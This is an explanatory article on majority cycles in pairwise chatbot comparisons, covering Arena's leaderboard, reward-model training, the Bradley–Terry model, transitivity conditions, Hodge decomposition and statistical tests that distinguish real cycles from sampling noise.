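# Majority cycles in large pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers

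## How pairwise votes become a ranking, and how majorities can run in a circle

A group's preferences form a majority cycle when more than half of its members prefer A to B, more than half prefer B to C, and more than half prefer C to A. Scholars of elections have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers use large collections of pairwise comparisons to rank and train chatbots. In each comparison, an evaluator, usually a person but sometimes a language model, picks one of two answers to the same prompt. Software then reduces these picks to one score per chatbot or per answer. The scores put the chatbots or answers in a single order, and no single order can agree with every majority in a cycle.

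### From one vote to a leaderboard

The best-known source of these comparisons is Arena, a website where anyone can compare chatbots. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, inside the research group LMSYS, and later became a company called LMArena, then Arena. In January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on a little over 50 chatbots, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). On 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard listed 427 chatbots and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

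A comparison on Arena begins with a prompt that the user writes, so the questions are whatever people want answered. As Arena's *How It Works* describes, two chatbots reply with their names hidden, the user votes for the better reply, and the site then reveals the names. A user who can't decide can keep chatting until a winner emerges, or press the "tie" or "both are bad" button, which Chiang and colleagues describe. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from the mode in which users choose the two chatbots themselves.

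For ranking, each exchange becomes one row of data with the prompt, the names of the two chatbots and one of four labels (first chatbot wins, second chatbot wins, tie, or both bad). *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses an early public release of 32,980 such rows covering 20 chatbots. A decisive vote is a row whose label names a winner.

Arena chooses which chatbots to compare in each battle. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), publicly available chatbots usually have equal chances of appearing, with extra appearances for new and leading ones, and a new chatbot needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. Arena also discards some votes, for instance where an answer revealed which chatbot wrote it or where a user's voting pattern looked statistically odd. Arena turns a tenth of ordinary one-chatbot sessions into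 battles, and has counted the votes from them since 12 May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In these battles, users favoured the answer on the left, and a chatbot was more likely to win if it came from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena estimates both biases alongside the scores and corrects for them.

The next step is to pool the votes, adding together those from different people, prompts, languages and dates before calculating win rates. If A and B have met in 200 decisive votes and A won 130, A's win rate against B is 65%. Doing this for every pair gives a table of win rates with some entries missing. The 427 chatbots form 90,951 possible pairs, and the votes average roughly 100 per pair, but Arena doesn't spread them evenly. It also retires old chatbots from battles, so a chatbot that left in 2024 has never met one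 that arrived in 2026. The pairs that did meet form the comparison graph, a network with chatbots as its points and those pairs as its links. As long as the whole network is connected, a statistical model can still put every chatbot on one list by using common opponents.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model for this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. It gives each item one positive number, its strength, and sets the chance of a win to that item's share of the two strengths:

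P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 2. Then A beats B in 6/9 of votes (67%), B beats C in 3/5 (60%), and A beats C in 6/8 (75%). The odds of A beating B are 2 to 1, and the odds of B beating C are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives the odds of A beating C, 3 to 1, so the first two win rates determine the third.

Most work uses the natural logarithm of the strength as the item's score. With scores a and b, the same formula reads

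P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

and the log-odds of a win, ln(p/(1−p)), equal a − b. In the example the log-odds are 0.69 for A over B and 0.41 for B over C, and they add up to the 1.10 for A over C. That is a demanding thing to ask of data, more demanding than anything a mere ranking requires.

Software fits the scores by looking for the set that would make the recorded votes most probable. Arena weights the votes so that pairs it showed often do not dominate, and it adds terms for the style of an answer so that a chatbot gains less from, for example, length. It then publishes the scores on a scale that resembles chess ratings. On 22 November the top two chatbots, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, scored 1,527 and 1,520. Under the chess convention, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 7-point lead therefore predicts that the leader wins 51% of decisive votes between the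 two, and its 222-point lead over Granite 4.1 8B, a small chatbot at 1,305, predicts about 78%.

Arena also gives every score a confidence interval and uses the intervals to calculate a range of possible ranks for each chatbot. A chatbot's best possible rank counts only the rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank counts every rival whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. This range accounts for luck in the votes but would not reveal a cycle, because three chatbots whose majorities ran in a circle would still get three scores and three intervals. Close leads can also depend on very few votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top chatbot in a public release of 57,477 Arena votes by flipping three of them. They picked those three for maximum effect,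 and random changes barely moved the ranking as a whole.

### From preference data to a reward model

Developers also collect comparisons to train chatbots, and the items compared are then the answers themselves. One example is Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which *Decoding Alignment* (2025) covers. Crowdworkers wrote a message to a chatbot, asking for help with a task or raising any topic they liked, and chose between two replies. The published data contain about 160,000 such pairs. Each row contains a prompt, the answer the evaluator chose and the one they rejected.

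Other collections were labelled differently. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on four public ones. In HelpSteer3, professional annotators also wrote out their reasons for each choice. Another collection consists of computer programs, and its makers planted bugs in code and labelled the correct version the winner, so the labels don't depend on anyone's taste. "Preference data" can therefore mean anything from a stranger's liking for one reply to a fact about which program works. Disagreement, and with it cycles, should arise mainly where the labels record personal taste.

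The developer uses these rows to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. For each row, the program scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula again converts the difference into a probability, here the probability that an evaluator would make the recorded choice. The penalty for the row is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the chosen answer scores 1.1 higher, the probability is 75% and the penalty is 0.29. If it scores 1.1 lower, the probability is 25% and the penalty is 1.39. Training adjusts the program in small steps to reduce the total penalty over all rows. Because the result is a rule for scoring, not a fixed table of scores, it can also score answers that no evaluator has compared.

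In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high reward. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, write the objective as the expected reward minus τ times a measure of how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point. They note that τ is typically small, so what the chatbot learns depends mostly on the reward model's scores.

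### Condorcet's three evaluators

Majority votes can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but the numerical scores produced by leaderboards and reward models cannot. The standard example dates to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 and needs only three evaluators. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B.

| Comparison | A>B>C votes for | B>C>A votes for | C>A>B votes for | Majority |
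|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

Each evaluator has a consistent ranking, and the circle exists only in the group's majority votes. It can arise even when the three rankings have unequal support. If 45% of a large population hold the ranking A>B>C, 30% hold B>C>A and 25% hold C>A>B, then A beats B with 70% of the votes, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 55%. As long as these are the only rankings, the cycle lasts while each has less than half the population behind it. Once 51% hold A>B>C, A beats both B and C, and the cycle is gone.

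A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item by majority. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other, and in Condorcet's example there is none. The Smith set, which exists even without a Condorcet winner, is the smallest group of items that each beat every item outside the group. In Condorcet's example it contains all three items. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that item.

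Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no majority cycle. Around a cycle, each score would have to exceed the next and the last would have to exceed the first, which is impossible. Without a cycle, some item must be unbeaten, because otherwise one could keep stepping from each item to one that beats it and eventually return to an item already visited. Placing the unbeaten item first, removing it, and repeating with the remaining items produces a ranking that agrees with every majority. The Bradley–Terry model requires much more than this agreement, since its formula also determines the size of each majority.

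### A cycle underneath a winner

A set of answers can contain both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four answers to one prompt. A beats B with 51%, B beats C with 51%, and C beats A with 54%, which forms a cycle. The fourth answer, D, beats A with 53%, B with 52% and C with 51%, so it is the Condorcet winner. The cycle affects only the order of second, third and fourth place.

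If D instead loses to the other three, the Smith set becomes A, B and C, and no answer beats all the rest. The cycle has the same percentages as before, but it now affects the choice of the best answer because it is at the top of the order. A report that a dataset contains cycles is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where in the order they occur.

Cycles can be longer than three, but if every pair has met and no pair is tied, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to one of three. On Arena, the condition that every pair has met often fails. If A and C have never met, the data can contain this cycle of four but no cycle of three.

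### Chatbots and answers

The letters A, B and C have stood for chatbots in some places and for answers in others, and treating the two as the same causes much confusion. Fang and colleagues make this distinction between two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. A leaderboard gives each chatbot one score, while a reward model scores a prompt and an answer together.

A cycle among chatbots occurs in votes pooled over many prompts. Across everything users asked, A's answers beat B's more often than not, B's beat C's, and C's beat A's. A cycle among answers concerns three fixed texts written for a single prompt, with a majority of evaluators behind each step. Either can occur without the other. If Condorcet's three rankings belong to three prompts instead of three people, and everybody agrees about each prompt, the chatbots cycle even though the answers to every single prompt form a consistent ranking.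 *TAME* (2026) contains a numerical version with scoring categories in place of voters. A scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three categories, B scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, and C scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. B beats A in two categories out of three, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two, while all three average 0.6. Conversely, evaluators' majorities can cycle over the answers to one prompt, and the cycle can disappear when that prompt is pooled with thousands of others.

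The evidence on cycles among chatbots is also separate from the evidence on cycles among answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for cycles among chatbots, using 57,477 Arena votes on 64 of them. Such votes provide very little evidence about cycles among answers, because an Arena user typically writes a prompt, sees two answers and votes once, and one vote on one pair cannot reveal a cycle. To find cycles among answers, researchers need several people to compare at least three answers to the same prompt. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) comes closer to that, with 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people. The theorems of Liu and colleagues on how often cycles should arise also concern answers to one prompt, but they are derived from assumptions about how people rank, not from votes.

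## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and what it returns when the assumption fails

A majority cycle violates the Bradley–Terry model, but win rates can also depart from the model's formula when every majority fits a single ranking. Someone who finds a departure therefore learns little about cycles until they know whether it involves one.

### From a mere ranking to an exact formula

The least demanding condition on win rates is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that whenever A wins at least half the votes against B, and B wins at least half against C, A also wins at least half against C. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that this holds exactly when one ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with all the majorities. A majority cycle violates the condition, and so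 does a slightly milder pattern in which A and B tie, B beats C, and C beats A.

Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts the size of the majorities. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that if A really ranks above B, A should do at least as well as B against any third item. Moderate stochastic transitivity, an intermediate version, requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two rates.

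A stricter condition gives every item a score and makes the win rate depend only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = F(a − b)

F is the link function, a curve that rises with the difference in scores and treats both sides alike, so that F(t) + F(−t) = 1. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve, while Thurstone's 1927 model uses the cumulative normal curve. Makur and Singh (2025) explain in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* that, in such models, random noise shifts both scores in each comparison and the item with the higher total wins. The distribution of the noise determines the link function.

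These two curves give nearly the same results at moderate win rates. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A beats C 69.2% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 69.4% under Thurstone's model. The difference matters more at high win rates. If both rates are 90%, Bradley–Terry gives 98.8% and Thurstone's model gives 99.5%, so C wins one vote in 82 against A under the first and about one in 190 under the second.

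Every link model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The conditions therefore nest, and *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gives their order. The table keeps two win rates at 60% and varies only the third.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Strictest condition that holds |
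|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | None (majority cycle) |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Strong stochastic transitivity, or a link with a flat stretch |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | Score differences under a rising link |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | Bradley–Terry |

A 75% win rate for A over C would also violate the Bradley–Terry model, but in the opposite direction. It would still fit a model with a different increasing link function, and it does not resemble a cycle.

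Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that some link fits three items, provided the link may have flat stretches, but it doesn't guarantee this for four. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of choices and car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%, so under any link the gap in score between 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both makes the gap between 1 and 3 larger than the gap between 2 and 4. Car 1 should then beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the rates are 87.5% and 100%. A buyer who considers both fuel economy and comfort would choose this way. The cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and the buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 and otherwise compares comfort. The rates contain no cycle, but no link can reproduce them from a single score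 for each car.

Shah and colleagues also cite older choice experiments in which particular links failed while strong stochastic transitivity usually held up. Those experiments didn't involve chatbots, but they are a reason to expect misfit without cycles. Bradley–Terry also has only n−1 free scores for n items, as Fang and colleagues note, so on Arena it models the win rates of 90,951 pairs with 426 numbers.

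### Adding up log-odds around a loop

One can check whether the Bradley–Terry model holds without fitting scores, by computing cycle sums. A cycle sum is the total of the log-odds of each comparison around a closed loop, taken in the direction of travel. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the cycle sum is zero on every loop, as long as the comparison graph is connected and no win rate is 0% or 100%.

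If scores exist, the log-odds around a loop from A to B to C and back are (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a), which cancels to zero. Conversely, suppose every loop sums to zero. We can then give any one item a score of zero and give each other item the sum of the log-odds along some path from it to that item. The choice of path makes no difference, because two paths with different sums would together form a loop with a nonzero sum. If A and B were compared, one path from A goes first to B, so A's score equals the log-odds of A over B plus B's score. The difference between their scores is therefore the log-odds, as Bradley–Terry requires.

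*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares this assumption to a market in which people swap goods directly. If nobody can make a profit or a loss through a series of swaps that ends with the original good, each good has a single price. Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons as exchange rates do along a chain of swaps, and the score corresponds to the logarithm of the price.

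If every pair has been compared, checking the loops of three is enough. If some pairs are missing, it may not be, for the same reason that a majority cycle of four need not contain one of three. With four 60% majorities in a circle and no other pairs compared, the log-odds around the only loop sum to 1.62, while Bradley–Terry requires zero. A comparison graph with no loops fits Bradley–Terry perfectly whatever the win rates are, because the model constrains them only around loops.

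The scores can reflect things other than quality even when every cycle sum is zero. Suppose evaluators favour concise answers, and each answer's length adds a fixed amount to its log-odds. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that these amounts cancel around every cycle and become part of the scores.

The way a developer builds a dataset can also produce a perfect fit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider a developer who draws the chosen answer from one source and the rejected answer, independently, from another. The Bradley–Terry formula then holds exactly, even if no evaluator's preferences influenced the data. An answer's strength is the chance that the first source produces it divided by the chance that the second does.

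### Three majorities of 60%

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the votes. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, so there is no majority cycle. But the results still don't fit Bradley–Terry. A 60% share means odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model multiplies the odds of A over B by the odds of B over C, so A should beat C by 2.25 to 1, or with 69% of the votes. In log-odds, the loop from A to B to C and back to A adds up to 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405, but the model requires zero.

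One score with another link could explain these rates only if the link is allowed to have flat stretches. Shah and colleagues allow them, and a link that gives 60% for every positive lead fits perfectly. Evaluators who recognise the better answer six times in ten, however much better it is, would vote like this. Okahara and colleagues require the link to rise everywhere, which rules out a fit because A's lead over C is larger than its lead over B, so A's rate over C would have to be above 60%. The difference between the two requirements makes no practical difference here, since a link that rises everywhere could fit if A's rate over C were just 60.1%.

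Software will still return scores for these votes. A good approximation to what it returns comes from the Hodge decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues brought to ranking from geometry. Write ℓᵢⱼ for the log-odds of item i over item j, and wᵢⱼ for the number of votes between them. Choose the scores s that minimise

Σ wᵢⱼ (ℓᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))²

where the sum runs over all pairs that met. This is ordinary weighted least squares. It splits each log-odds into a score part and a remainder:

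ℓᵢⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + cᵢⱼ

The remainder c is the cyclic part. At the minimum, the weighted remainders at each item add up to zero, so whatever advantage an item has left over against some opponents it gives back against others. The remainder can only circulate. The two parts are also at right angles in the geometric sense, which means that their squares add up:

Σ wᵢⱼ ℓᵢⱼ² = Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)² + Σ wᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ²

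The cyclic share is the last sum divided by the first. It is the fraction of the squared, weighted log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce.

With equal numbers of votes for every pair, an item's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of items. A scores (0.405 + 0.405)/3 = 0.270, B scores 0 and C scores −0.270. The differences between scores give 0.270 for A over B and for B over C, where the actual log-odds are 0.405, and 0.541 for A over C, where the actual log-odds are also 0.405. The remainders are 0.135 for A over B, 0.135 for B over C and 0.135 for C over A. They form a cycle in which each step is a third of the cycle sum. Each step is also a third the size of the original log-odds, so the cyclic share of the squared log-odds is one ninth.

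If C instead beats A 60% of the time, each item wins one matchup and loses the other by the same margin, so the model gives them all the same score.

| | A beats C with 60% | C beats A with 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | No | Yes |
| Cycle sum | 0.405 | 1.216 |
| Scores of A, B and C | 0.27, 0, −0.27 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Predicted rates for A over B, B over C, A over C | 57%, 57%, 63% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
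| Cyclic share | 11% | 100% |

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also calculates how much the cyclic part worsens prediction. When win rates are not far from 50%, the average penalty per vote for the best scores exceeds the lowest possible average by about an eighth of the average squared cyclic part. The difference is 0.002 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Treating every vote as a coin toss gives a penalty of 0.69, so even a complete cycle of 60% majorities makes little difference to a reward model's overall accuracy figures.

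### A cyclic part is not a majority cycle

The name "cyclic part" is misleading, because the cyclic share is a poor guide to whether majorities form a cycle. If A beats B with 60%, B beats C with 60%, and A beats C with just over 50%, there is no cycle, but the cyclic share is close to two thirds. The share can also be tiny when there is a cycle. If three chatbots form a cycle of 51% majorities and a fourth beats each of them with 80%, the cyclic share is below 0.1% when every pair has the same number of votes.

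Using the wrong link function can produce a cyclic part even when a single score explains all the rates. In the earlier Thurstone example, a single score explains the rates of 90%, 90% and 99.5% on the normal curve, but the same rates measured in log-odds have a cyclic share of about 0.7%.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They divide the remainder into a part that circulates around loops of three and a part that circulates only around longer loops. If the loops of three dominate, they suggest, the order of close neighbours is unreliable but the order of distant items can still be trusted. They imagine a large group of gourmets who can't agree on an order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A leaderboard could show the same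 pattern. However, the certificate is an average over all pairs, and the chatbots readers care about most are often the close neighbours at the top.

### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

In the 60% example the fitted scores at least put A, B and C in the right order, but that isn't guaranteed. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* constructs a case in which the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small. The paper attributes the uneven rates to limited attention, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause. Every majority favours the better answer, so A is the Condorcet winner.

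If C's score is zero and each pair receives the same number of votes, then for small ε the best-fitting scores a and b satisfy 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε. This gives a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so the fit ranks B above A.

The paper reports that the reversal persists at ε = 0.4, where the win rates are ordinary. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The full Bradley–Terry fit predicts that B beats A 53% of the time, A beats C 73% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time.

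The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B has more total wins. With 100 votes per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 88 = 128, and C wins 52. B's larger margin over C outweighs its loss to A. The fit always chooses scores that reproduce each item's total number of wins. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that in any link model, the item with the higher score has the higher win rate against every third item. So when all pairs meet equally often, the order of the scores is the order of total wins.

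Strong stochastic transitivity would have prevented this, because it would have required A to beat C at least 88% of the time. When this condition holds and all pairs meet equally often, the better of two items does at least as well against every third item, so it can't end up with fewer wins. The cyclic share in this example is 31%, even though it has no majority cycle.

### Why the schedule of comparisons matters

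If the three win rates stay the same but A and B meet in 300 votes instead of 100, A's victory over B carries more weight in the fit. The model then ranks A first and predicts that A beats B about 55% of the time, even though no evaluator has changed their mind.

Leaving out a pair has a larger effect. If A and B never meet, the model is fitted only to their results against C, which A beats 60% of the time and B beats 88% of the time. The model then predicts that B would beat A 83% of the time, when in fact A beats B 60% of the time. If A and C never meet instead, the fit puts A first. In both cases the comparison graph has no loop, so the model reproduces the data exactly and no test of fit could detect a problem.

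How often each pair is compared affects only the precision of the scores if the Bradley–Terry model is true, but it also affects what the scores measure if the model is false. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the standard training loss is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one probability stands in for another) between true and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. For a reward model, these weights depend on which answers the developer chose to compare, and a pair that was never compared has no weight.

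When win rates are near 50%, this penalty gives almost the same scores as the weighted least squares above. Further from 50%, the scores differ, and Okahara and colleagues warn that for win–loss data even a balanced schedule no longer guarantees that the fit recovers the score part cleanly.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* instead defines the scores as the least-squares fit to the log-odds of all pairs, each counted equally, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. The target then no longer depends on how many votes each pair received, but estimating it requires a credible win rate for every pair, including those that were rarely or never compared. Arena's own weighting of votes also reduces the effect of uneven counts, but it can't fill in the missing pairs.

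Elo, the chess rating system that adjusts both players' scores slightly after each game, has the same problem. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo fails to recover the ranking component of some very simple games that contain no cycles. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) finds that Elo may not produce a consistent order even for transitive data if the matchmaking is arbitrary.

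### What a rejection of Bradley–Terry leaves open

In a statistical test of Bradley–Terry, the null hypothesis is that some set of scores, passed through the logistic curve, generated the votes. The alternative includes everything else, such as a majority cycle, a buyer who weighs economy against comfort, or a single score with a differently shaped curve. Makur and Singh's test checks one chosen curve at a time, so rejecting the logistic curve doesn't show whether another curve would fit.

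*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one score per player but learns the curve that converts score differences into win probabilities from the data, requiring only that it never fall. This improved predictions and rankings in experiments that included Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. Some of the standard model's misfit there seems to come from its curve, since the new model fits better even though it can't represent cycles either.

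Other rejections have even less to do with cycles. Tang and colleagues rejected Bradley–Terry on all eight datasets they examined, including chess, Go, Scrabble and a set of Arena votes. For seven of the datasets, they estimated scores from a random half of the games, then tested whether adding the two players' scores as extra terms improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. (They used different extra terms for the Arena votes.) A Bradley–Terry fit can already use the difference between the two scores, so only their sum can add anything. If the sum has an effect, the player listed first does better or worse depending on how strong the pair is overall. This violates the model, but it can happen without any three players beating each other in a circle. On six of the eight datasets, Elo and its close relatives still predicted results better than systems designed to allow cycles. Tang and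 colleagues attribute this largely to sparse data, on which a simple but wrong model can predict better than a flexible one.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, test whether item scores explain more of the votes than they would if the directions were random. They stress that a positive result does not validate any particular link function. A fitted ranking is also weak evidence that the votes support one. In one of their examples, five items are compared in eight pairs, each pair twice with the same result, and the preferences largely form cycles. Least squares still returns an order, with C first and A last, although the scores explain only 6% of the squared results. When the directions are random, the scores explain at least as much 90% of the time.

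Evidence for a majority cycle therefore has to come from the pairwise win rates themselves. It requires a loop of three or more items in which each beats the next more than half the time, by a margin larger than chance would explain.

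## How to tell a real cycle from sampling noise

The votes on a pair are a sample, so the majority in the data can differ from the true majority. One or two such errors can create a false cycle or hide a real one.

### Cycles that come from chance

If three chatbots are evenly matched and each pair gets an odd number of decisive votes, no pair ties and each majority is a coin toss. Three coin tosses have eight equally likely outcomes. Six agree with some ranking of the chatbots, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction, so a quarter of such samples contain a cycle. Collecting more votes doesn't lower this share, because the chatbots are still evenly matched.

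A count of cycles means little unless we know how many would occur by chance. Twenty items form 1,140 triples. If all 20 items are evenly matched, 285 of those triples form cycles on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. The maximum for 20 items is 330 cyclic triples, so chance alone produces most of the possible cycles.

When the items do differ, more votes make false cycles much rarer. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 54% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for equally spaced scores. About 18% of samples contain a cycle with 101 votes on each pair, compared with 1.5% with 1,001 votes.

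### Cycles that small samples miss

Noise can also hide a real cycle, because narrow majorities take many votes to detect. The 95% confidence interval for a win rate near 50% extends about 0.98/√n on either side, where n is the number of decisive votes on the pair. For the interval to exclude 50%, a win rate of 55% takes about 380 votes, 52% takes about 2,400, and 51%, the rate that Arena's scores predict between its top two chatbots, takes about 9,600. Arena has roughly 100 votes per possible pair, and with 100 votes the winner needs a win rate of about 60% for the interval to exclude 50%.

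Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the sample matches the true rate. A chatbot with a true win rate of 52% falls short of 52% in about half of all samples, so 2,400 votes confirm its lead only about half the time. A cycle of three 52% majorities needs all three leads confirmed, which happens in one sample out of eight. To confirm all three with 80% probability, a researcher needs about 7,300 votes per pair, or 22,000 in total.

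### What the tests take as their starting point

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would be too unusual were that hypothesis true. The tests researchers use on pairwise votes differ mainly in their null hypotheses, so two of them can both reject, or both fail to reject, on the same data without contradiction.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What a rejection supports |
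|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity test | Weak stochastic transitivity holds | How much less probable the votes become if the win rates must fit a ranking | A majority cycle |
| Bradley–Terry lack of fit | One set of scores generated the votes through the logistic curve | Squared gaps between observed and fitted results | Misfit, with or without a majority cycle |
| Strong-transitivity deficit | A pair's win rate depends only on the gap between the two items' average win rates, and never falls as the gap grows | Average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity | No single score explains the rates, with or without a majority cycle |
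| Circular-triad count | Every comparison is a coin toss | Number of cyclic triples | Some consistent order, if the count is unusually low |
| SigRank | The direction of each result is a coin toss | Share of the results that scores explain | Some score structure, possibly alongside cycles |
| Reversed transitivity test | Weak stochastic transitivity fails | Evidence against the most plausible cycle | A ranking that agrees with every majority |

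### Starting from a ranking

Iverson and Falmagne's 1985 likelihood-ratio test has weak stochastic transitivity as its null hypothesis. According to Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, most tests of transitivity do too. The researcher finds the win rates that make the recorded votes most probable, then finds the most probable votes can be under rates that fit a ranking, and compares the two probabilities. If they are far apart, no ranking explains the votes well.

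With three items in a cycle, the smallest change that restores a ranking is to lower the weakest of the three majorities to 50%, so the result depends only on that majority. If A beats B with 70%, B beats C with 65% and C beats A with 52%, the evidence for a cycle is exactly as strong as the evidence that C really beats A more than half the time. Other researchers have tested pairs one at a time, including in studies of honey bees and gray jays, which Toyoda cites.

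A rejection here is direct evidence of a majority cycle, but a failure to reject may only mean that the sample is too small to detect one. With ten votes on each pair, this test would miss a real cycle of 60% majorities more than 99% of the time.

Tests of the Bradley–Terry model have a narrower null hypothesis and need fewer votes to reject it. With n votes on each pair and win rates near 50%, the cycle sum around three items has a standard error of about 3.5/√n. Three 52% majorities in a circle have a cycle sum of 0.24, which is distinguishable from chance at about 800 votes per pair, a third of the 2,400 needed to confirm each majority separately. The test needs fewer votes because it supports a weaker conclusion, since the cycle sum can be nonzero without a majority cycle. In the earlier example of three 60% majorities that fit a ranking, the cycle sum of 0.405 is well within the range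 expected by chance with 100 votes per pair, but not with 300.

To test a whole dataset, one needs a statistic that combines all the loops. The size of the remainder after fitting scores, which Jiang and colleagues called a certificate of reliability, is an obvious candidate, but they gave no rule for how large is too large. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, supply one. For each pair they take the gap between the average observed result and the fitted difference in scores, square it, multiply it by the number of comparisons, and add up the results:

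R = Σ nᵢⱼ (observed averageᵢⱼ − fitted differenceᵢⱼ)²

They work out how R is distributed when scores explain everything, so researchers can tell whether a given R is unusual. Their theory applies to results on a continuous scale, such as the points margin in a basketball game. For votes, they replace the observed average with the win rate and the fitted difference with the Bradley–Terry prediction. They report that this worked in preliminary experiments, but do not consider it fully satisfactory for win–loss data and call a better test an open problem.

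A parametric bootstrap is a practical way to set the threshold for votes. It has four steps:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the real votes.
2. Use the fitted win rates to simulate a new dataset with the same number of votes on each pair.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated votes and calculate the statistic.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

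The simulated data have the same missing pairs and uneven counts as the real data, so the threshold accounts for both. The same method works for the cyclic share, which is almost never zero in a sample even when Bradley–Terry is true. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reports a cyclic part in Arena votes that exceeds sampling noise, which is evidence that Bradley–Terry does not fit the votes but does not identify a majority cycle.

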